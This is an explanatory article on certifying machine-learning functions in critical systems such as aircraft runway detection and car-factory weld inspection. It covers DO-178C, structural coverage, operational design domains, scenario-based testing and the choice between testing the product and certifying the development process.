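# Validating AI functions on representative use cases to certify critical systems

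## Why learned functions do not fit the usual way of certifying software

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or severe damage. Aircraft, trains, cars and much industrial machinery are critical systems. Their makers increasingly want to assign some tasks to learned components, which get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI function is a task, such as finding a runway in a camera image, that a system performs using at least one learned component.

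A critical system normally needs outside approval before it carries passengers or works next to people. One way to win that approval for an AI function is to validate it on representative use cases. The maker runs the function on cases that resemble its real use, counts the failures, and compares the result with a level of performance that everyone agreed on beforehand. Engineers have long made this kind of argument for bearings and light bulbs, but it is unusual for software. It only makes sense once one knows how software is ordinarily approved and why a neural network cannot be approved the same way.

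### What certification decides, and who decides it

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a particular product or process meets stated requirements. The decision is based on evidence the applicant provides, and it is a weaker claim than saying the product or process is safe.

In aviation, public authorities decide on certification. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) names the best known as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, and Transport Canada. There are more standards on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) describes a family of them around IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions in programmable electronics. The family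 includes standards for cars, railways, robots and farm machinery, while aviation has its own.

The decision to certify a system draws on both verification and validation. Verification checks the system against its specification. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) presents it as a question for engineers to keep asking: are we building the system right? Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in real conditions of use. For example, an altimeter that shows metres, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if its crews fly in feet.

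Aviation engineers often use "validation" to mean only a check on the requirements. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an account of a draft standard for machine learning, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it as making sure that the requirements are correct, complete and suited to their purpose. Machine-learning developers instead use a "validation set", which is data they keep out of training and consult after each round to see whether the network has begun to memorise its examples. A network can score very well on such a set without anyone having tried it in the conditions its users will meet.

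### How airborne software earns approval

The main document for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind the document, traces the series back to 1982. The two bodies finished the current version in 2011, updating DO-178B from 1992 rather than rewriting it.

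The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents DO-178C, which is not law, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) has the same wording and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the product in question. Makers of learned functions have a reason to propose an alternative, unlike most makers of ordinary software.

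Certification starts with a separate safety assessment, which assigns the software a level based on how bad a malfunction would be. The levels run from A, the most critical, to E, which has no objectives. Holloway and Graydon observe that the scheme depends on that assessment and on the system requirements that come with it. If either is wrong, careful software work will not correct the error.

Engineers then write high-level requirements, refine them into more detailed low-level ones, and write code that implements those. They also record which requirement each piece of code and each test serves. This provides traceability, which means an auditor can follow a line of code up to a requirement, or a requirement down to its tests.

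Testers derive the tests from the requirements, never from the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it does as the right answer, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Even when every requirement is tested, the code may contain something that no requirement mentions and that no test therefore reaches. To find such code, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran.

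Some coverage measures are stricter than others. For example, a cockpit warning might be required to sound if the landing gear is up *or* the flaps are not set. In one test, the gear is up and the flaps are set, so the warning sounds. In another, the gear is down and the flaps are set, so it stays silent. These two tests achieve decision coverage because they produce both outcomes, but a program that never checked the flaps would pass them. A third test, with the gear down and the flaps not set, exposes the mistake. Together, the three tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

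For a decision with *n* conditions, MC/DC generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions and 100 tests a second, testing every combination would take almost 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne units. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, and only level A adds MC/DC.

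If every requirement has passed its tests, and those tests have run all the code, there is little room left for behaviour that nobody asked for. This reasoning does not include any estimate of how often the software will fail. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. That is part of why the industry came to rely on coverage.

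### Where a neural network breaks the chain

As an example, an aircraft might have a forward-facing camera and an AI function that must report where the runway lies in the image during the approach. The example and its figures are invented. The function uses a neural network, which is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program has adjusted the numbers in it, called weights, until the network's answers matched the runway positions that people had marked in a large collection of images.

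"Find the runway" is a good top-level requirement, but the more detailed requirements below it are hard to write. A rule describing a runway as a long grey strip with white markings that narrows towards the horizon fails when wet concrete looks white in low sun or snow covers the markings. The taxiway alongside is also long and grey and narrows towards the horizon. Each rule needs exceptions, which need exceptions of their own, and engineers use a network because they cannot write them all down.

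Developers can specify what the training and test images must contain. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues did this for a network that reads airport signs from a taxiing aircraft. Their requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, along with ranges for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. They don't describe what a sign looks like, which only the images show. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore conclude that the datasets define the network's behaviour and serve as the high-level software requirements.

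Traceability fails for a related reason. An auditor can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but cannot do the same for one weight among millions. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the aviation company Xwing point out that these parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them and that nobody can directly understand them. Dmitriev and colleagues partly restored traceability by tagging their images so that a tool could link each one to the data requirements it meets. The trail ends at the images, because the step from images to weights is the training itself. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) made an early proposal to trace single neurons to features of the input. Even where this succeeds, it describes what the network has learned and does not show that each part is there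 because a requirement called for it.

Of the usual certification measures, structural coverage fails most completely for learned functions. The program that runs the network performs practically the same steps whether the picture shows a runway in sunshine, a runway in fog or a car park. Every neuron takes some part in every answer, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it, "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case". Full coverage of the cockpit warning required careful test design, but here the first image achieves it. That gives almost no evidence about whether the function can find a runway, because this ability depends on the weights, which a count of executed code does not measure.

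DO-178C is still useful for an aircraft with a network on board. The camera software and the program that carries out the network's multiplications are ordinary software, and a bug in that program could make a well-trained network give wrong outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite two earlier industry reports which concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. It is still an open question what to add for the learned part.

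### Why results on cases carry more weight

When ordinary code passes a test, an engineer can infer something about untested inputs because she can read the code and see that they take the same path. She cannot read the runway network to find out why it succeeded on an approach in haze, so she cannot tell by inspection which other approaches it will handle. She can still test it on a great many approaches and reason from the share that passed. Software engineers used to set this kind of evidence aside, but here it is some of the best they can get.

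The old objection to statistics still holds in part. A network with frozen weights is as repeatable as most programs, because the same image always gives the same answer. Chance enters through the conditions of use, such as the weather, the light and the airport the crew is flying to. A failure rate therefore depends on those conditions as well as on the function. If the runway finder fails only in fog, it will have a very low failure rate in a desert and a high one on a foggy coast, even with the same weights. A success rate from tests predicts performance in real use only to the extent that the tests resemble that use.

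The second difficulty is how rarely the most critical systems are allowed to fail. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a target of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or roughly 114,000 years. They compare this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for AI in general. The comparison is rough, since one figure is per hour and the other per answer, and a wrong answer need not be a dangerous failure if another part of the aircraft catches it. Still, a good test score alone is unlikely to be enough to certify a level A function.

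Regulators appear to accept the shift but not to rely on it entirely. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance, an early part of the new aviation rules for machine learning, calls for performance tests on independent data that reflect operational conditions, along with evidence about the training data and how well people can understand the outputs. They also report that the FAA worries the draft industry standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

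### Two things people mean by a "representative use case"

A use case is one application of an AI function, with its purpose, users and conditions. Engineers may call a use case "representative" when it is a trial application that stands for a whole class of products. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, took one such application to the FAA, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation. The company and the FAA used this low-risk function to work out what evidence should accompany a neural network.

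Researchers choose pilot applications of this sort for what they can teach. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, scored four candidates before choosing a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway's centre line after touchdown. They gave the complexity of the AI, commercial interest and publishability a weight of 9 each, and safety criticality a weight of 1. This is sensible for a research project, but it doesn't reflect how often anything happens in service. Success with a pilot application also doesn't automatically carry over to other applications. The Collins network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, but no such algorithm exists for a photograph of a runway.

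In the other meaning, representative cases are a set of scenarios for testing a single function that together reflect its real operation, including both common and rare conditions. Chiaroni (2021) uses this meaning in *Building trust*, which calls for simulation together with tests of scenarios representative of the field of use. Chiaroni, who was then in charge of a French state programme on certifying AI, also asked how many tests would be "enough" but did not offer a number. A pilot application can help a regulator decide what kind of evidence to accept, but only a set of scenarios that reflects real operation can supply a failure rate. From here on, "representative" is used in this second sense.

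For the runway finder, each approach counts as one test. The camera takes thousands of pictures during an approach, but they are nearly identical, and a fog bank that hides the runway in one will usually hide it in the next. Counting each picture as a separate test would therefore make the evidence look far larger than it is. A failure is a wrong or missing runway position. The relevant approaches are those within the function's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work.

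## What industry asks for, and what a validation service provides

No published survey appears to rank validation on representative use cases first among the services manufacturers want from outside experts. Companies clearly want better evidence about AI functions, but the surveys either covered other topics or listed companies' wishes without ranking them.

### What companies have asked for

A 2021 market study by the consultancy EY-Parthenon comes closest in subject. The French government's investment office commissioned it to find out which industrial uses of AI need the most assurance before companies deploy them. According to ActuIA, a French news site, the consultants found that only 10 to 15% of companies had put AI into industrial use, and that 30 to 40% had not got beyond experiments. They also saw that manufacturers had a growing need for trust, and expected this to create a market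 for certifying or validating AI systems.

That is a market forecast. ActuIA's article doesn't give the number of respondents or list the services they could choose from, and it treats certification and validation as the same thing. It attributes companies' caution to a shortage of good data, doubts about the return on investment and laws that leave liability unclear. A validation service wouldn't solve any of these problems by itself.

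Evidence from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for critical systems, suggests instead that industry wants help building AI functions, which comes before testing them. Thirteen companies and research institutes, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, founded the programme in 2021 with 45 million euros for four years. It interviewed its industrial partners about why they were adopting AI so slowly. ActuIA reported in 2022 that their main worry was having no reliable design framework to follow.

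The summary of the programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), describes guidelines and a method for designing, integrating and evaluating learned components, but it contains no ranking of services either. IRT SystemX (2025), the research institute that led the programme, says the two main obstacles for industry are getting from demonstrators to real deployment and keeping up with changes in science and regulation. Thales (2026) wants an engineering life cycle which ensures that AI systems carry out their intended functions, and only those, at the desired level of performance. Tests on representative cases can measure performance but are much worse at showing that a system does only what was intended.

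In the largest relevant survey, the European Commission's *User Needs for Technology Infrastructures* (2025), 328 companies answered an online questionnaire about shared facilities for developing and testing technology. The survey was not about AI. Companies rated eight kinds of support and could add others. Help with developing a new technology or process was rated "highly needed" by 145 companies, the most for any option, followed by testing in conditions close to real life, with 131. Help with meeting standards was a separate option, so none of the eight covered what certification requires, which is realistic testing whose results count towards approval. The Commission also warns that it recruited companies partly through industry associations, and so may have reached those already interested in the subject.

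The EU has facilities for trying out AI, which Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* presents as a way to move AI from research to real deployment. In January 2020, while planning the facilities for manufacturing, the European Commission brought together 73 people from companies, research organisations and governments. The notes of that meeting, the Commission's *Workshop on AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Manufacturing* (2020), list seventeen needs in no order of importance. They include training, easy access and data ownership. Another is validation and certification, with the same test criteria in every facility and a certificate for products that pass.

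The European Commission also polled people at its workshops on these facilities, and its *Manufacturing TEFs* gives the results. No question had more than 28 voters and none asked for a ranking of services, although one participant wrote that small firms would want some kind of certification from the facilities. According to Barbieri's *TEF* (2025), the manufacturing network, AI-MATTERS, now offers start-ups and small firms free testing on production lines or "in representative scenarios". This shows that the network's funders expect demand, but not that companies would pay for the testing.

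People who build AI do rank performance near the top when asked about properties rather than services. *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 50. Correctness, roughly whether the outputs are right, ranked as the most important property, ahead of the model's relevance, its efficiency and how easily a company can deploy it. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, reports that German companies in car making, finance and food manufacturing often wanted concrete tools and clearly defined performance thresholds. Both findings are consistent with demand for a validation service, which measures correctness against a threshold, but they are equally consistent with demand for better in-house testing.

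Other surveys address the question less directly. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 110 practitioners about how they build and check their systems, but provides little information about what they would buy. EASA asked aviation professionals how far they would accept eight hypothetical uses of AI. The average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*, and two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Professionals are evidently reluctant, but these figures do not show what evidence would change their minds.

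### Renault's weld inspector

A case at Renault explains the demand better than any of these surveys. The company built an AI function that judges from pictures whether welds on vehicle chassis are good, to help a human operator spot faults. Checking the welds is critical because they affect the car's safety. Renault used a neural network because people who are not software experts can train one. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) describes the function as one of the first use cases in Confiance.ai.

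The classifier performed very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes the same reluctance. Renault had established that the system was feasible, but the managers hesitated to use it at stations where an operator was monitoring quality, especially for critical welds.

Neither account lists the managers' objections, but some are easy to imagine. One is that a classifier can score well overall and still make the mistakes that matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that one weld in 200 is faulty. A program that approves every weld would be right 99.5% of the time and would never find a fault. A manager would want to know how many faulty welds the classifier misses, which she can't tell from its overall accuracy.

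She might also ask where the test pictures came from, because lamps age, lenses get dirty, and a new batch of steel may reflect light differently. Air Liquide, an industrial gas company, uses cameras to count its stock of bottles outdoors. It had trained the system mostly on sunny daytime pictures, and IRT SystemX reports that the counts were noticeably worse at night and in bad weather. A test using only sunny daytime pictures would not have revealed this. Confiance.ai researchers then wrote software that cleans up the pictures before the bottles are counted, which halved the counting error at night and brought precision above 98%.

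For the weld inspector, the Confiance.ai team tried to build arguments that the quality managers would accept. They deliberately damaged weld pictures, for example by adding dead pixels, blurring them or changing the brightness, and measured how the classifier's accuracy fell as the damage grew. Braunschweig and colleagues point out that only the owner of the function can say which kinds of damage are relevant, how much is realistic, and how the result relates to the quality requirement. For example, a factory needs to know how blurred its own pictures get to make much use of a curve of accuracy against blur.

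The team also used explanation methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the classifier's output. If the highlighted part is the weld and not, say, a clamp beside it, the manager has some reason to think the classifier is using the right part of the picture, but she still doesn't know how often it is wrong. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts thought these methods could help find errors such as biases, but did not think they could settle whether a model is safe to use.

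Confiance.ai had anticipated that technical results might not persuade anyone, so it accepted a use case only if an authority had raised a problem of acceptability and the function's owner would help judge the proposed tools. Here the authority was the factory's own quality department, so its approval would not count as certification in the strict sense. But much as in certification, someone has to sign off on a function whose workings they cannot inspect, and the developers need to find out beforehand what evidence that person would accept.

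The same kind of task later became an open competition. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) describes a challenge on detecting weld quality, based on a use case from an unnamed major European car manufacturer. Several former Confiance.ai partners helped set up the association, which maintains the programme's methods and tools. In its challenges, the industrial sponsor chooses which qualities to assess and how to measure each one, and the organisers combine the measurements into a single trust score. Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the score rose from 30 to 85.

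This is impressive progress, and it suggests that researchers can improve a function a great deal once someone defines "trustworthy" in numbers. It is less useful as evidence for approving a particular classifier. A combined score can't be read as a failure rate, because a gain on one quality can offset a weakness on another. If the organisers scored every submission on the same pictures, some of the improvement may also come from competitors adapting to those pictures.

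### Components that buyers cannot look inside

Renault had its own classifier, with the code and the training data, but manufacturers buy many other components from suppliers. Car makers, for example, use smart cameras from other companies, and Braunschweig and colleagues note that the buyer has no access to the cameras' source code, training data or development process. The buyer's engineers therefore can't check how the supplier chose its training pictures.

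The buyer can still point the camera at a road and compare its answers with what is there. Testing on cases needs only the device, a set of situations and the correct answers, so the supplier can keep its secrets. This is probably the best practical argument for it. Braunschweig and colleagues add that the buyer must state clearly what she expects the component to demonstrate. They thought Confiance.ai's main contribution in such cases would be good questions to put to the supplier, more than technical tools to answer them.

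Confidentiality also restricts companies that own their functions. Some Confiance.ai partners wanted to try the programme's methods but could not share their use cases. Partners can sometimes provide a public dataset or a well-known network instead, but these substitutes rarely come with a full record of their development, so they have limited use for judging a whole development process. The programme therefore let partners apply the methods inside their own companies. This protects confidential information, but an outside authority then has to trust the company's reported result unless an independent tester also gets access.

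An authority also needs evidence that it can understand without becoming an expert on the network. Fresz and colleagues found that German practitioners regard the AI Assessment Catalogue, a guide of roughly 160 pages, as a de facto standard but struggle with its length. A test result can be much shorter. In a hypothetical example, a tester might report, "The classifier missed 3 of 1,000 faulty welds from this plant, and the agreed limit was 10." A quality manager or an inspector could understand this at once, and could dispute it by asking how the tester found the welds or who agreed the limit.

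### A validation service from start to finish

To answer such questions, a tester needs a procedure that everyone agrees on before the test. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets one out in detail. Doms ran AI services at TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. The three wrote the paper to influence the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft, so they argue for the method as well as describing it. The method has three parts, illustrated below with a weld inspector whose details and figures are invented.

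The tester and the company start by writing down where the function will work. Nessler and colleagues call this the technical distribution of the application, and it has to be precise enough that someone could draw samples from it. It can describe how to collect a single picture at random, since nobody can write a formula for the probability of every possible weld picture. For the weld inspector, the instructions might be to pick a welding station in the plant and a minute of the production year at random, then photograph the next weld with a specified camera at a specified distance. An engineer who didn't work on the development should be able to follow them and collect the same kind of pictures. "Welds in a car factory" would be too vague, because two readers could disagree about whether it includes the night shift or aluminium parts.

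The next step is to decide how well the function must perform. In ordinary risk management, engineers take the likelihood of a fault as given and decide how to deal with it. Nessler and colleagues argue that for a learned function, engineers choose the likelihood, so the risk analysis should produce a target for it. Suppose the analysis shows that later checks catch most faulty welds, and that the remaining risk is acceptable if the classifier misses no more than one faulty weld in 100. The company would also set a limit for false alarms, since a classifier that rejects every weld would meet the first limit.

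The tester then collects new welds by following the written instructions. An inspector establishes separately whether each weld is sound, and the tester counts the classifier's mistakes. She can use the counts and the number of welds to calculate how confident she can be that the classifier meets both limits. She must draw the samples after training, and the developers must know nothing about them. According to Nessler and colleagues, even something an engineer remembers about the test samples would invalidate the result if it influenced the design.

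For the same reason, they reject the idea of a fixed set of test pictures that a certification body could use for every applicant. Such sets work well enough for comparing methods in research, but once a certificate depends on the result, nobody can rule out that information about the pictures will leak into training. Nessler and colleagues go further and call the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set unless the set was drawn at random from a defined distribution after training. By that standard, a set of cases that experts carefully picked to look typical would not qualify.

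Collecting fresh samples takes a lot of work. If one weld in 200 is faulty, a random draw of 10,000 welds will contain only about 50 faulty ones, far too few to judge reliably whether an AI function misses at most one faulty weld in 100. Nessler and colleagues accept that this effort is often unavoidable, but they allow testers to sample critical situations more heavily, or to use some synthetic pictures, if the testers give a precise mathematical justification.

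The customer gets a statement of the confidence with which the classifier meets the limits, and it covers only one version in one set of conditions. If Renault retrained the network, the new version would need its own test, because small changes in training can produce a very different network. Using the classifier in another plant could also invalidate the result, just as the runway finder's failure rate would differ between a desert and a foggy coast.

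### Certifying the development process instead

LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, offers a different kind of certificate. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* explains that its auditors examine how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains functions that use machine learning. LNE drew up the standard with a working group of developers, evaluators and users set up in 2020, and invited public comments. Certification is voluntary and open to companies in any sector. LNE audits a certified company again after one and two years, and the company must renew its certificate after three.

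The standard sets no requirements for the AI functions themselves. An auditor can check that a company defined its measures and its test protocol, looked after its databases and compared the finished function with its specification, but does not decide whether missing one faulty weld in 100 is acceptable. A company with an undemanding specification could presumably meet the standard if it followed its own procedures well.

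There is still a good case for certifying processes. One certificate covers every function that a company develops under the same processes, while a product test covers only one function. An audit can also find problems that a test would miss, such as the lack of a plan for when a function gets worse in service. LNE includes maintenance in its certification because AI systems can lose performance over their lifetime. Aviation authorities are also used to evidence about processes, because DO-178C relies heavily on how developers did their work. Fresz and colleagues conclude from the two German studies that AI certification will rest mainly on analysing processes. Many of the companies in those studies also wanted clear performance thresholds, which a standard for all sectors can't provide.

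LNE's customers seem to value the certificate partly for its effect on buyers. An employee of Colas, a construction company, says on LNE's website that the certificate helped reassure potential customers. LNE chose which customers to quote, but the reason is plausible, because a buyer comparing suppliers may find it useful to know that one of them has agreed to an audit.

The case for testing the product is that a careful process does not guarantee a good network. Nessler and colleagues stress that nobody can predict what the training of a large network will produce, so an audit of the process cannot show how often the finished function fails. Buyers of closed components have another reason to prefer tests, because the supplier may not let anyone audit its process.

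A company can have both its development process certified and its product tested, and LNE does both kinds of work. The finished products it evaluates include systems for air traffic management and medical devices that contain AI. For Renault's quality managers, though, the product test looks more useful. They already knew who had built the classifier and could ask how, but they lacked a reason to believe that it would catch the faulty welds in their own factory, which a certificate for the development process would not have given them.

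## Describing the conditions and scenarios to be tested

Engineers need a list of cases to test a finished function. A purpose such as "find the runway in a camera image" is too general, because it does not specify whether the function has to work at night, on a grass strip or through a wet lens. Engineers therefore first write down the conditions in which the function must work, and then describe specific sequences of events within those conditions, precisely enough for someone to run them.

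### Drawing the boundary

The written conditions are the function's operational design domain (ODD). The engineering society SAE introduced the term in a standard on levels of driving automation, and EASA later adapted it for aviation. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) points out that the aviation version covers only the learned part, whereas the original covered a whole driving system. An airliner may well be able to land in fog that its camera function cannot handle, so the aircraft and the function need separate operating limits.

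An ODD is mostly a list of parameters with a permitted range for each, plus some exclusions. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a format for automated road vehicles. It groups conditions into scenery such as lanes and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and moving objects such as other traffic. An ODD in this format can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, and the boundaries have to be objective. "Good visibility" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether a hazy morning counts.

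A short ODD for the runway finder might look like this, with invented figures:

| Parameter | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon | Night, twilight and a lower sun |
| Visibility | 800 m or more | Less than 800 m |
| Runway type | Paved, with painted stripes at the threshold | Grass, gravel, or snow over the stripes |
| Distance from the runway | From 5 km, or from wherever the runway comes into view if that is closer, down to 300 m | Farther out, and the last 300 m |
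| Approach angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | Steeper or shallower approaches |
| Camera condition | In focus, with dirt or water on at most 2% of the lens | Ice, cracks or a dirtier lens |

The required detection distance depends on the visibility because no camera can find a runway 5 km away through mist that hides everything beyond 1 km. Without that condition, every misty approach would count as a failure.

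Cappi and colleagues did the same for a real runway detector. They started with six numbers that give the aircraft's position and orientation. The distance, for example, ran from about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres, and the vertical angle of the path from 2.2° to 3.8°. Then they added exclusions. The aircraft could be on the approach to only one runway, because an object detector cannot choose between two parallel ones, and the whole runway had to be in the picture. Finally, they restricted the ODD to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which produced their synthetic pictures, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights.

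The daylight restriction came from the developers' tools, not from pilots' needs. That is fine for early research, but an applicant for certification who kept adding such exclusions could end up with a function that passes its tests and is of little use. In *LARD 2.0*, a revision of the same dataset, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) criticise the original on similar grounds. The original dataset covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, and it sampled aircraft positions in a way that produced unrealistic landings.

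The revised ODD covers 260 airports, many of them with several runways. It allows the aircraft to roll up to 30° to either side when it is more than 4.5 kilometres from the runway, but only 10° within the last 2.5 kilometres, presumably because an aircraft may still be turning far out and should be nearly level close in. The ODD is still restricted to good weather because some of the image sources still cannot show other conditions.

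People describe conditions in terms such as metres of visibility, but the network receives only pixels. Cappi and colleagues therefore translate the conditions into image properties such as contrast and brightness, though the translation is never exact. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that boundaries drawn for the whole system do not always match those that matter for the learned part.

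EASA expects applicants to provide evidence that an AI-based system works safely within its "declared operational domain", but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to define that domain.

According to ISO 34503, no practical ODD will cover everything in the real world. The standard therefore separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the set of conditions the vehicle will actually meet. A vehicle that can meet conditions outside its ODD needs a safe fallback, and ISO considers it important to test scenarios in those conditions too. A runway test at 700 metres' visibility would check whether the function withdraws, which requires a way to detect that the aircraft has left the ODD.

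### Three levels of detail

Engineers write scenarios to describe what happens under the conditions set out in an ODD. The usual way of organising these scenarios grew out of work connected with PEGASUS, a German government-funded project on automated driving. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argue that driving enough kilometres to show safety, as makers of driver-assistance systems had done, would be too expensive for more automated cars. They propose deliberately varying the situations instead, and describing each one at three levels of detail.

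A *functional scenario* is a description in words. Menzel and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. For the runway finder, it might be: "The aircraft approaches a wet runway with the sun low ahead, and a crosswind from the left makes it fly with its nose turned into the wind." A pilot can read this and point out anything that is missing.

A *logical scenario* replaces the verbal description with parameters and their ranges. Here the sun might be 5° to 15° above the horizon and within 20° of the runway's direction, while the aircraft's nose points 3° to 10° to the left. The scenario can also include rules that link the parameters, such as a larger nose angle for a stronger wind, and the probability of each value. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a United Nations regulation to specify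 logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

A *concrete scenario* has one value from every range. For example, the sun is 8° above the horizon and 4° to the right of the runway's direction, the nose points 6° to the left, and the runway is a specific one at a specific airport. Testers can run a scenario only at this level of detail, and a logical scenario contains any number of concrete ones.

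Bougacha and colleagues use concrete scenario files. One places an aircraft on the approach to runway 14R at Toulouse-Blagnac, gives its position and orientation as six numbers, and sets the date and time. Several mapping tools and flight simulators can generate an image from the same file, but the images do not match exactly because the tools put the same coordinates in slightly different places. An error of a few metres at a runway corner makes the recorded correct answer unusable, so the team had to correct the runway coordinates separately for each tool.

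A concrete scenario also needs criteria for passing and failing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with such criteria. For the runway finder, the criteria must include how far off a reported position can be before it counts as wrong. If the developers choose that distance after seeing the results, they can make it large enough for narrow failures to pass.

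### Where the scenarios come from

The three levels give scenarios a form, but someone still has to devise or find them. Experts are one source. Cappi and colleagues suggest including complex situations such as crosswind landings, where the pilot has to align the nose with the runway before touching down. Pilots can supply many such cases from experience. Menzel and colleagues observe that experts describe situations in differing amounts of detail, so a project needs an agreed vocabulary before it can combine their contributions.

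Experts are likely to miss cases that are easy for people and hard for a network. Cappi and colleagues found that tyre marks help people recognise a runway, whether or not they are aware of using them. A network may come to rely on the same marks, which a newly resurfaced runway doesn't have. But a pilot asked to list difficult landings would be unlikely to think of a clean runway in good weather.

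Hazard analysis works backwards from a harm to the conditions that could cause it. An analyst might start with an aircraft that lines up with a taxiway, infer that the function reported the taxiway as the runway, and ask when that could happen. It might happen, for example, when the runway markings are worn and the taxiway beside them is freshly painted. Menzel and colleagues describe a systematic version for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. The analysts combined every element of their scenarios with descriptions of how the vehicle's functions could fail.

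This method finds dangerous combinations of conditions that nobody has experienced yet. It can still miss failures the analysts did not list and situations their vocabulary cannot describe. It also produces mainly dangerous cases, with few of the ordinary approaches that make up most of the function's use.

Recordings of real operation supply those ordinary cases. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can pick concrete scenarios out of a recorded motorway drive and assign each to a logical scenario, creating a new logical scenario where none fits. For aircraft, Bougacha and colleagues point to the position signals that aircraft broadcast, which a tool could convert into their scenario format. Recordings also show how often each situation occurs, which engineers need to know to weight the test cases.

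Recorded data contain only what happened while someone was recording, so a rare event may not appear even in years of data. Crews also divert or delay in bad weather, so the worst conditions appear less often in recorded landings than they occur in reality. The recording equipment can also skew the data. In the real landing pictures that Cappi and colleagues took from YouTube videos, the runways sit slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of where people had mounted their cockpit cameras.

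A project has good reason to use all three sources, because each covers some of what the others miss. Together they could still miss a fault that is difficult only for the network and occurs in conditions too rare to appear in the recordings.

### Covering combinations

Even a good set of scenarios leaves many combinations of conditions to test. Suppose the engineers describe an approach with ten parameters and divide each into four values, such as four bands of visibility. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If each simulated approach took two minutes, running them all in sequence would take about four years.

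Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures are triggered by a single condition or by two together. For example, low sun and a wet runway may each be harmless but together produce a glare that hides the markings. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which gives 720 pairs of values to test. A single approach covers 45 of them, so at least 16 approaches are needed. The real number is somewhat higher because approaches inevitably repeat some pairs, but a few dozen well-chosen approaches are enough to cover them all.

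Failures that occur only when three conditions combine are harder to catch. Three of the ten parameters can be chosen in 120 ways, and each choice has 64 combinations of values, which makes 7,680 triples. One approach contains 120 triples, so 30 approaches can contain at most 3,600, less than half. Testers also have to leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as a dry runway in heavy rain. Menzel and colleagues require test scenarios to be free of such contradictions.

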